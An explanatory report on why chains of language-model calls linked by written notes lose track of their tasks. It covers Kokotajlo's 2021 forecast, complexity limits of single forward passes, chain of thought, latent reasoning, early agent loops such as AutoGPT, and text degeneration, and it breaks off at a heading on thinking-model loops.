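# Chains of language-model calls linked by written notes: why they lose track of their task, and how far training helps

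## The 2021 forecast and the terms it rests on

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Ordinary software can run the network repeatedly, adding each prediction to the text before the next run, so the model can write sentences, pages, or a running record of its own work. Many AI systems now depend on such records. The model writes a plan, reads it back, carries out a step, notes the result and continues, sometimes for hours. Several models with different roles may also pass text to one another. These systems sometimes lose track of what they are doing. In 2021, before such systems existed in any useful form, people were already speculating about why this would happen and whether more training would fix it.

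Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* contains a forecast on this point with a date attached. Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote the essay in August 2021 as a history of the years ahead. He started with 2022 and wrote each later year, through 2026, as if the years before it had happened as he described. He expected real events to diverge from this story quickly, and offered it as the most plausible detailed one he could write.

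In the chapter for 2024, the large models of the day "aren't really that agentic", meaning that they do little to pursue a goal over time. Kokotajlo describes one run of the network as "a snap judgment based on loads of experience". Some systems therefore string many runs together into a "stream of consciousness", in which each run leaves "notes-to-self for the next one". Even after further training, the AIs easily get "distracted" (Kokotajlo's quotation marks), and their text tends to "wander into some silly direction and ultimately produce gibberish". Kokotajlo calls systems built from several model calls "bureaucracies". They do some impressive things in 2024, but for most tasks nobody can yet get them "to do OK all the time".

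Hardly anyone could have checked this against experience when it appeared. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that in 2021 only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI. Even they could not keep a conversation going, he says, because the models free-associated from whatever prompt they received and might turn it into a paragraph-long story.

### How a model writes text

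Language models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The unfinished sentence "To make tea, first boil the" has seven tokens, counting the comma. The software converts them to numbers and runs the network over all seven once, which is called a forward pass. The pass outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, such as 0.90 for "water", 0.06 for "kettle", and very small amounts for everything else (these figures are invented). The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the end. A second forward pass then runs over all eight tokens. If that pass yields a comma and the next one yields "then", the text after three passes is "To make tea, first boil the water, then".

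In symbols, if the text so far is x₁, …, xₙ, a forward pass computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the previous ones in place. The formula treats tokens that a person typed the same as tokens that the model produced. Suppose the software happens to pick "car" instead of "water". The next pass then has to continue "To make tea, first boil the car", because the basic procedure has no step for erasing the word. The model may write a correction further on, but the mistake stays in the input to later passes.

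Software usually stores intermediate calculations from earlier passes to save time. The text fully determines those calculations, so what the model writes next depends only on the text and the random draws. Information from one pass can therefore reach a much later pass only through the text.

The context window is the text that a model can read at one time. Text outside it has no influence on the next token. An agent that works for hours, opening web pages and running programs, produces more text than the window holds. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, then determines what to drop, what to summarise and what to save in a file for later. It also runs the loop, operates the tools, keeps the memory files and makes any calls to other models.

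In this report, notes-to-self are text that a model writes for its own later forward passes to read, either in the same context window or in a file. Examples include an intermediate sum in a calculation and a list of finished tasks. A stream of consciousness is an unbroken chain of such notes with no outside structure or checks.

The network consists of billions of adjustable numbers. Initial training sets them so that the network gives high probability to the token that comes next in a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training after this, and it takes two main forms. In one, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the numbers to make the model more likely to produce similar text. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the adjustment makes the better-scored behaviour more likely.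 For example, a model might attempt the same arithmetic problem a hundred times while a program checks the answers. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts, including the working that led to the answer. During reinforcement learning the model continues from text it has written itself, as it does in use, whereas during training on finished examples it continues from text written by someone else.

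### Five claims in one passage

Kokotajlo's passage on 2024 runs several forecasts together, and some of them could be right while others are wrong. It contains at least these five:

1. A single forward pass resembles a snap judgment.
2. Developers will build systems that chain forward passes together through notes-to-self.
3. The chains get distracted and end in gibberish.
4. Fine-tuning helps less than people had hoped.
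5. The systems sometimes do impressive things but are not dependable.

The snap-judgment claim is about what the network can compute, and researchers can test it by comparing a model that must answer immediately with the same model after it has written out some working. The claim that developers would chain passes together is about engineering practice, and can be checked against what developers went on to do. Testing the claim about gibberish requires reading or measuring the text of long runs. That claim covers both losing track of the task and producing unreadable text, and the first can happen without the second.

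The claim about fine-tuning is the hardest to pin down, because Kokotajlo does not state whose hopes he means or how high they were. A measurable substitute is to compare how many steps a chain stays on task before and after training. In the story's 2024, companies spend their money on fine-tuning and adapting the models they have, and train nothing substantially bigger, so the trouble is not due to a lack of effort.

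Kokotajlo's standard for dependability is demanding, since a system must do OK all the time. One that handles a task acceptably nine times in ten doesn't meet it, though it might be well worth paying for. The phrase "most tasks" also allows for some on which the systems of 2024 were already dependable.

The forecast is about 2024, so how capable agents are and how well they stay on task in late 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it. Their performance does bear on the story's later chapters, in which agents largely stop losing track of their tasks.

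### What was to come in 2025 and 2026

In the chapter for 2022, Kokotajlo introduces bureaucracies with the example of a user telling an assistant to buy a USB stick. An outer system activates a "smart buyer" skill, itself a small bureaucracy, which searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews of a few products, and makes the purchase. Another skill might build a personal website from the user's files. In the forecast, such systems are not very useful in 2022, though people hope a working one would generate data for training better models. Most of the new apps of 2023 do not work yet, but some of them start to work in 2024.

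In Kokotajlo's forecast, the change comes in 2025 through Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. Developers use a large pretrained model as a component of a larger system, "a bureaucracy but with lots of learned neural net components", and train the whole system by reinforcement learning to get good at tasks "in a sort of agentic way". To keep it from adapting only to other AIs, they also have it play large numbers of humans through a website built for the purpose. By then, developers are less interested in making models bigger. They work on making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before they answer, and on training those bureaucracies to generalise.

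In Kokotajlo's forecast, fine-tuning a model before placing it in a chain disappoints in 2024, but training the assembled system succeeds the next year. He does not spell out the reason. The natural reading is that fine-tuning trains only one part of the system, while letting the whole system play a game to the end and scoring the outcome can reward notes for being useful to later passes.

In the forecast's 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". The technology from Diplomacy combines the general knowledge of pretrained models with the purposefulness of game-playing AIs, and assistants start doing serious economic work. Everything people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, now works. Kokotajlo writes that "it just took bigger and more advanced models". The story gives no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the different kind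 of training and how much from better underlying models.

### Kokotajlo's retrospect and an outside grading

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, took Kokotajlo back through the essay chapter by chapter. Kokotajlo explained the forecasts as a series of obvious next steps. Once a model predicts text well, developers train it to generate text well, which produces a chatbot. Next they train it to write at length to work towards a better answer. Kokotajlo said this is "basically chain of thought", the now common name for reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The essay had called it notes-to-self. Developers then arrange for one agent to call another and a third to review the work. The essay called these arrangements bureaucracies, and Kokotajlo equated them with what developers now call agent frameworks.

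The first of these equivalences is only approximate. A chain of thought normally sits in one context window and leads to one answer, while Kokotajlo's notes-to-self also include the longer records that an agent keeps, partly in files, over hours of work. A result about one may not hold for the other.

Kokotajlo called his own story about the training route "totally wrong". He had imagined that developers would combine language models with game-playing and use games as part of the training. Instead they built reinforcement-learning environments made of mathematics problems, coding problems and web research. A Diplomacy-playing AI, Cicero, did arrive early and was playing at a good human level in 2022. But its opponents did not know that they faced a machine, and Kokotajlo recalls that the developers feared people would otherwise trick it into giving everything away. In a later note on *What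 2026 looks like*, he also judged that the success was less general than he had expected. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side of video games. Most of them are visual and many run in real time, so a model needs a large and expensive number of tokens to follow the action, and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra revenue.

So the forecast for 2025 was broadly right that reinforcement learning would turn language models into agents, but the practice material was different. Collier and Kokotajlo did not return to the sentence about gibberish. Their discussion of 2024 dealt with model sizes, the chip shortage and propaganda. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, has the same emphasis. It lists chain of thought and inference scaling (using more computation when answering) among the earlier essay's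 successes, and acknowledges that the essay "got many things wrong".

In a comment on the essay, Thane (2025) credited it with foreseeing "troubles with agency", along with elaborate bureaucracies and a wave of investment in apps that did not quite work. Kokotajlo replied that the essay had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. People close to the technology may therefore have expected chained models to struggle, but acquaintances' approval of a long essay is weak evidence of what they thought about one sentence in it.

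The most systematic check is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). Spicer went through the chapters for 2022 to 2024, picked out everything that could reasonably count as a prediction, and scored each one 2 if unambiguously right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if unambiguously wrong.

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
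| 1 (ambiguous or near miss) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(Spicer's own totals, 8 for the ambiguous forecasts and 6 for the wrong ones, contain an addition error.) The mean mark calculated from the counts is about 1.7 for 2022, 1.4 for 2023 and 1.1 for 2024. Spicer found a decline from year to year unsurprising, particularly because Kokotajlo had aimed to write a story that was right in its general direction, not predictions for others to mark. Each prediction also received a mark from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and every one that turned out plainly wrong had scored at least 3, the mark for a speculative forecast that follows an existing trend.

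Spicer counts both of Kokotajlo's sentences about bureaucracies as predictions, and quotes them as examples of forecasts that OpenAI's o3-mini missed when asked to extract predictions from the essay. The totals by year don't show how Spicer marked the two sentences, and neither is among the forecasts Spicer singles out as most impressive or furthest off. Their marks would carry limited weight anyway, because Spicer spent about an hour on the whole exercise, relied mostly on intuition with an occasional quick search, and revised several marks after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland. Spicer also had two relevant general impressions, that the specific technical forecasts did better than those about society, and that the essay as a whole was too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do.

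Neither the interview nor the grading establishes whether chains of notes wandered into gibberish in 2024. That takes experiments on the chains themselves, which can give a clear answer only if the question is about a specific kind of failure.

### Four failures that go by the name of drift

People say that a model "drifts" when a long run goes wrong, and they use the word for at least four different things. To illustrate them with Kokotajlo's errand, suppose a user has told an agent to buy one USB stick for no more than $15, including delivery. The agent text below is invented.

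Degeneration is the collapse of generated text into repetition or nonsense:

> The best stick is the stick with the best stick the best stick the best stick the best

This is the only one of the four that "gibberish" accurately describes. Anyone can recognise it without knowing the task, and a simple program that counts repeated phrases can catch much of it.

With accumulated error the text reads well and stays on the task, but a wrong step gets into the notes and later steps build on it:

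> The stick is $12 and delivery is $4, which makes $14, so the order fits the budget with $1 to spare.

The true total is $16. If the agent then places the order, the purchase is a reasonable step based on a wrong total. Someone has to redo the sum to find the error. A run of several hundred steps has several hundred places to check, and errors too small to matter on their own may add up.

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal while the text stays fluent:

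> Several reviewers raise the question of encryption, so I will now write a guide to encrypting files on portable drives.

The remark about the reviewers may be true and the guide may be excellent, so a reader can see what is wrong with the sentence only by comparing it with the instruction. The agent can also drift so slowly that each step looks like a reasonable continuation of the last, which makes it hard to say at which step it left the task.

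State loss is the loss of facts about what the agent has done, decided or discovered so far:

> I have found a suitable stick for $13 including delivery and will place the order now.

The agent wrote this after it had already placed the order. The price, arithmetic and goal are all correct, but the user will receive two sticks. The problem is visible only in the shop's records or an earlier part of the agent's own history. It often arises when the order confirmation has dropped out of the context window or a summary of the earlier work has omitted it.

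One of these failures can cause another. Omitting the $15 limit from a summary is state loss, but the resulting $40 purchase will look like goal drift to anyone who sees only the receipt. An early arithmetic mistake can lead an agent to work on a problem that does not exist. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the four failures if they record only whether the agent finished its task, and a training method that reduces one may do nothing for the others.

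In Kokotajlo's sentence, "distracted" describes goal drift and "gibberish" describes degeneration. He presents them as earlier and later stages of a single decline, in which a chain that wanders far enough eventually stops making sense. An agent that strayed from its task for hours in clear, grammatical prose would support the first half of the forecast and count against the second. The "dumb mistakes" that Kokotajlo mentions elsewhere in the chapter for 2024 come closest to accumulated error. Nothing in the passage corresponds to state loss, although every system that works beyond the limit of its context window has to deal with it.

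## What written notes add to a single forward pass

Developers accept the risk of drift because a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of work in which each step depends on the one before. Kokotajlo called such a pass a "snap judgment". Since 2022, researchers have made that idea precise for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

A transformer is a stack of layers. Each input token has its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer updates each vector, using what the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones. A layer updates all the vectors at once, so a result that layer 5 computes for one token can't affect later tokens until layer 6. A single pass through a 32-layer network can therefore do at most 32 of these updates in sequence. A longer input adds vectors to update in parallel, but it doesn't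 raise this limit.

Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass takes the token as input, so layer 1 can use whatever it records about a result from the top layer. A model that writes a hundred tokens of working runs a hundred passes in a row, each able to build on the last.

### Adding ten numbers

Suppose a model has to add 7, 4, 9, 3, 8, 6, 2, 9, 5 and 8, and the very next token must be the answer. The network has nowhere to write a partial sum, but it could add the numbers in pairs inside its vectors:

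- Round 1: 11, 12, 14, 11, 13
- Round 2: 23, 25, 13
- Round 3: 48, 13
- Round 4: 61

Each round needs at least one layer. Ten numbers take four rounds and a thousand would take ten, so pairing goes a long way before the layers run out. (A trained network may use some quite different method.)

If the model may write before answering, it can produce the running sums "7, 11, 20, 23, 31, 37, 39, 48, 53, 61". For each new sum, a pass finds the latest sum and the next number on the list and adds the two. That work stays the same whether the list has ten numbers or ten thousand. But the model needs more passes, and a mistake in one sum carries over into all the later ones.

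Addition is an easy case for a single pass. The order of the numbers does not matter, and a network can add a list of any length in a fixed number of layers. A harder task is to track five cups in a row through a list of instructions that each rearrange them. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs does not reveal where the cups end up. The network can still merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, but the number of rounds of merging grows with the length of the list.

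He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a task of this kind, with 60 possible arrangements. Without written notes, two-layer models could follow about the first 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110, however many came after. The training supplied the correct arrangement after every instruction, so the models did not fail for lack of feedback. Models without notes lost no accuracy on lists of 128 additions in clock arithmetic, where totals wrap round at 60.

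### What theory establishes about one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems that a wide but shallow circuit can solve. They trace this limit to the transformer's design, which does as much as possible in parallel to speed up training on vast amounts of text.

More exactly, if a transformer's internal numbers have a precision of O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens, then any problem it solves in one pass lies in a class called logspace-uniform TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. "Logspace-uniform" means that a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for every input size. The class includes counting and addition.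 If standard conjectures hold, it doesn't include solving systems of linear equations or following an arbitrary finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads). The cups are such a machine, with their arrangement as the state.

The theorem applies only once inputs are large enough, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, and a transformer may easily solve the same problems on small inputs. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they calculated that a transformer with 32 layers, as in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, can follow a finite-state machine through inputs of up to 107 symbols. With 80 layers, as in a larger Llama model, the figure is about 440,000, which works out to a doubling for every four extra layers.

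So a single forward pass could in principle do a lot of computation. But these figures describe what suitably chosen weights could do, and training may not find such weights. He and colleagues described their task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and included a full table of what each instruction does. When the models had to answer immediately, none scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing, even with only four instructions.

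### What intermediate text makes possible

How much the notes help depends on how many the model may write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) derived the following results for an input of length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding a list of numbers |
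| About log n | Only problems that need memory of about log n | No concrete problem known to benefit |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some problems beyond that | Following the cups |
| About n² | Includes finding routes in a directed graph | Whether one-way streets lead from A to B |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

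A general formula lies behind the table. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer solves after writing t(n) tokens. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side means that a transformer that writes t(n) tokens can do anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps. The right side means that it can't do anything that requires more memory than about the length of its notes. (A second upper limit, on time, is roughly t(n)² + n².) The left side depends on slightly idealised versions of the transformer's components. The claim that writing n tokens lets a transformer do something no single pass can do also depends on an unproven conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe.

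In the proof for finite-state machines, the transformer's notes are the machine's successive states. The transformer reads the whole input, then writes the state after each symbol as a single token. Each pass finds the previous state in the latest token, uses attention (the mechanism by which a layer reads other positions) to look up the next input symbol, and applies a fixed table to get the new state. The latest note holds everything that matters about the past, and it is correct as long as the previous note was correct and the pass made no mistake.

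Real notes are rarely like that. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well, and they suggest studying whether fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, would help. In the Qwen3 experiment, written notes made the task possible, but accuracy fell quickly as the number of instructions grew. The 32-billion-parameter model, when allowed to finish its written reasoning, got 62% right with four instructions and 29% with eight. No model scored above 7.5% with more than eight.

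### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

People using GPT-3 found that such notes were useful before researchers had published much about them. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* of links includes entries from 2020 in which anonymous forum users got the model to work through arithmetic in the voice of a fictional character. Another user that year had GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. Kokotajlo's notes-to-self of August 2021 thus extrapolated from a trick that hobbyists already knew.

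Nye and colleagues turned it into a training method a few months later, in *Show Your Work* (2021). They trained models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation into a "scratchpad" before giving the result. One task was to evaluate a polynomial, such as 3x² − 2x + 5 at x = 4. With only a few examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 8.8% when the model answered directly to 20.1% when it used the scratchpad. With fine-tuning, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

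In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues found that large models needed no special training to benefit from writing out their reasoning. The researchers put eight worked examples before each question, with the reasoning written in ordinary sentences. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Small models gained nothing and often wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

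Two further experiments tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra tokens but no useful text to read back. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. A 137-billion-parameter model scored about 6% on GSM8K in both cases, the same as with no reasoning, compared with 14% when it wrote a chain of thought before answering. The result with dots shows that extra forward passes don't help by themselves, at least for a model that hasn't been trained to use them.

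He et al. ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating models trained that way. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler, and forced an immediate answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On a harder competition from 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning entirely.

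Sentence order matters so little, even though the steps depend on one another, because the model had already done them before the last pass, which only had to find the sentence containing the answer. When the researchers kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 competition, the model got 33% right, and that half already contained the answer to 38% of the problems. The experiment therefore shows that the model works out its answer while writing the text, but gives little indication of which sentences contributed.

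Larger models solved more problems with their notes erased, with accuracy on MATH-500 ranging from 13% to 33% and the largest model scoring highest. But the share of problems that depended on the notes stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest.

### What one pass hands to the next

Besides the new token, each pass reads, at every layer, the internal vectors that earlier passes computed and stored, usually called activations. Information can therefore reach later passes without appearing in the text. For example, if an earlier pass has computed by layer 20 that a product review looks fake, a later pass can use that result from layer 21 upwards.

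The channel carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from layer 20 can reach layer 1 only if the model writes it down. The channel also carries only information that the text already determines. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on this in their proof of the memory limit, where they keep only the tokens written so far, discard everything else after each pass, and recompute it when the next pass needs it.

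When the harness starts a fresh context window from a summary or saved notes, the old activations are lost along with the text that produced them. For example, after an agent reads twenty product pages, its activations may encode a negative assessment of one seller. If its notes list only prices, the new window starts without that assessment. Only the summary or notes carry over, so the agent has to choose what to record before it is clear what later steps will need.

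Measured in bits, the text channel looks narrow. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. An internal vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, nearly four thousand times as much. Most tokens convey far less than 17 bits because they are predictable. In the earlier example of boiling water for tea, "water" had a probability of 0.90 and so carried only 0.15 bits, while the less likely "kettle" would have carried about 4 bits.

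This comparison exaggerates the difference. The vector's figure measures storage space, and nobody has shown that a network fills that space with useful information. Notes can also be longer than one token, and a thousand tokens can hold up to about 17,000 bits. The facts whose loss ruins an errand are short, such as the $15 budget or the fact that the order has gone through. An agent that forgets them had enough room to write them down, but either left them out of its notes or failed to use them in a later pass.

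### Passing vectors instead of text

Researchers can test whether the narrow channel matters by widening it. Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, did this with a method called Coconut, which feeds the last layer's output vector directly back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The model does this for a few steps, then writes its answer in ordinary text.

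The training starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on agents that operate mobile phones, formally describes the procedure. The reasoning in each worked example is divided into M chunks. Stage m replaces the first m chunks with m vectors, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. By stage M, only the final answer remains. No one specifies what the vectors should contain, and training shapes them only through their effect on later text.

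Coconut did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K but better on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through many connected statements. Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Hao and colleagues got 34.1% on GSM8K with Coconut, 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with neither. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. They think this is because a vector can keep several possible paths open, while a written step commits the model to one.

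Later methods vary what goes into the vectors:

- CODI (Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to match, at certain points, the internal vectors of a version that writes its reasoning out, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes. With GPT-2 it came within about a percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K.
- SoftCoT (2025) gets its vectors from a small assistant model, and trains only the component that translates them for the main one.
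- Soft Thinking (2025) feeds back a blend of token vectors weighted by probability. After "first boil the", the next input would be 90% "water" and 6% "kettle", with traces of everything else.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses Coconut, SoftCoT and Soft Thinking as baselines for a newer agent design, so the idea is still being actively developed.

Coconut's vectors may not work as intended. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) altered the intermediate steps of Coconut and of models that reason in writing. Altering the written reasoning changed the answers considerably, while altering Coconut's vectors made little difference. The paper also finds that Coconut uses shortcuts in the test data. It concludes that the vectors act largely as placeholders, so they evidently carry little information despite their large capacity.

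Text also filters out small disturbances that vectors pass on. A written "7" is exactly a 7 to every later pass, however uncertain the network was when it chose it, so a disturbance vanishes unless it is big enough to change the token. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the tradeoff, in which continuous states help a model explore several paths but accumulate noise from step to step. For a run of thousands of steps, the coarseness of text could well be an advantage. Vectors also don't remove the need for many steps in a row. He and colleagues prove that any fixed number of vector steps has the same kind of limit as a single pass.

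These results don't support the idea that models drift because text carries too little information, but they don't rule it out either. The experiments used short problems and small models (the largest in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* has 4 billion parameters), and they scored answers, not whether a model kept to its goal for hours. A fair test would give two otherwise identical agents a long task and let only one pass vectors across its context resets.

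### The first agent loops

A chain of thought becomes an agent once some of what the model writes has effects outside the text. The simplest design fits in a few lines:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat:
    thought = model(history)                # think
    action = model(history + thought)       # act
    if action is "finish": stop
    observation = carry_out(action)         # observe
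    history = history + thought + action + observation   # append
```

Yao and colleagues introduced this pattern in *ReAct* (2022). They showed PaLM a few examples of people solving tasks by alternating thoughts with actions such as searching Wikipedia. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best version completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best version that acted without writing thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, slightly worse than the 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without search.

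In a sample of runs examined for the ReAct paper, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of plain chains of thought and none of ReAct's, since the search results kept ReAct to what the articles contained. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for plain chains of thought. In one frequent kind of error, specific to ReAct's loop, the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions and could not get out. The ReAct runs were at most seven steps long.

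In the spring of 2023, two hobby projects brought the loop to a wide audience. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT on 30 March. The user gave it a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 then chose the commands, writing out its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of itself before each one. The prompt included a warning that the model's short-term memory held only about 4,000 words and an instruction to save important information to files immediately. BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. One call to the model carried out the top task, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third put the list in order. The original script ran for as long as tasks remained, though each result could lead to more, and it had no separate check on whether it had reached the goal.

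AutoGPT soon became known for getting stuck. That April, Han Xiao reported in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* that users found it looping without solving their problem. Xiao blamed the small set of available commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem into parts. The loops were also expensive. Xiao put the cost of a fifty-step task at $14.40 at the prices of the time, because each step sent the model a nearly full context window again.

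The design also made the agent prone to state loss, in which it lost track of what it had already done. When earlier attempts no longer fitted in the window, AutoGPT had access to them only if it had saved a note and the software retrieved it. Otherwise, a search that had already failed twice could still seem reasonable, because the window held no record of the failures. A user would have seen a fluent plan, a reasonable self-criticism and then the same search again. A year before the date of Kokotajlo's forecast, chained models were already unreliable in roughly the way he expected, but the text they produced while repeating themselves was mostly readable English.

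## Repetition and gibberish in text a model feeds back to itself

Kokotajlo's strongest claim is that a stream of notes will "ultimately produce gibberish". AutoGPT's loops don't confirm this, because their text stayed readable. But well before 2021, researchers had a reason to expect the text itself to break down.

### Trained on human text, run on its own

A language model first learns from text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue text it wrote itself. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch exposure bias, because this training never exposes the model to its own predictions. For example, people hardly ever write "first boil the car", so training barely prepares a model to continue from those words. If the model writes them, its next prediction is less reliable, which makes a second odd word more likely.

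One remedy at the time was to mix some of the model's own guesses into the training text while still asking it to predict the original next word. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that this can teach the model to repeat itself. If the original sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. They instead had the network write more and more of each sentence as training went on, and used reinforcement learning to reward sentences that overlapped with a human version. When the network picked its most likely word at each step, their method outperformed several others at summarising, translating and captioning images. The sentences were short, typically 10 to 30 words.

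### How fast mistakes can multiply

Researchers who train robots to copy experts had already worked out how bad the mismatch can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a theorem from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost J over T steps satisfies

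J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 per step and a task of 100 steps, the learner makes 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes do not lead to more mistakes. If they do, the average is at most 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as many.

The square in the bound comes from runs that never recover from a mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and a learner that never recovers gets that step and every later one wrong, T − t + 1 steps in total. Summing over t gives an average of about 4.9 wrong steps in the example, below the bound of 10 but far above the 0.1 expected if mistakes stayed isolated. About nine runs in ten contain no mistakes, and the others have 51 wrong steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, the same learner would get an average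 of 368 wrong, compared with 1 if its mistakes stayed isolated.

Ross and colleagues also show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the learner has a low error rate in the situations it reaches by its own actions and its mistakes are recoverable. If a single mistake adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3, that is 0.3 in the example. Their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in every situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. They tested it on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Doing the same for text is harder, because somebody would have to supply the right next word after each odd sentence the model produced.

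The theorem gives an upper bound on mistakes, but it doesn't predict what they will look like or whether a given model will come near the bound. Human writing also contains slips and corrections, so training on large amounts of it gives a model some practice at recovering from mistakes.

### Repetition and nonsense in early models

Early models produced two opposite kinds of gibberish, depending largely on how the software picked each token. The usual control is the temperature τ, which changes each probability p to p^(1/τ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the earlier example, "water" at 0.90 was 15 times as likely as "kettle" at 0.06. At a temperature of 0.5, it is 225 times as likely. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

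*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, compared these methods. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall, got stuck in a loop. Drawing from the full list of probabilities gave the least comprehensible text, including the invented word "umidauda", because thousands of very unlikely tokens together come up fairly often. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. In the tea example, a share of 0.95 would leave only "water" and "kettle". This method gave better text, though the sample still confused whales with birds.

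*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) traced loops to the training data. Models repeated themselves more when their training text contained more repetition, and making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced repetition. Loops became milder as models grew and their training data improved, and by 2024 some chat models hardly looped at all. Loops became common again in thinking models, which learn to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

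### Why thinking models loop

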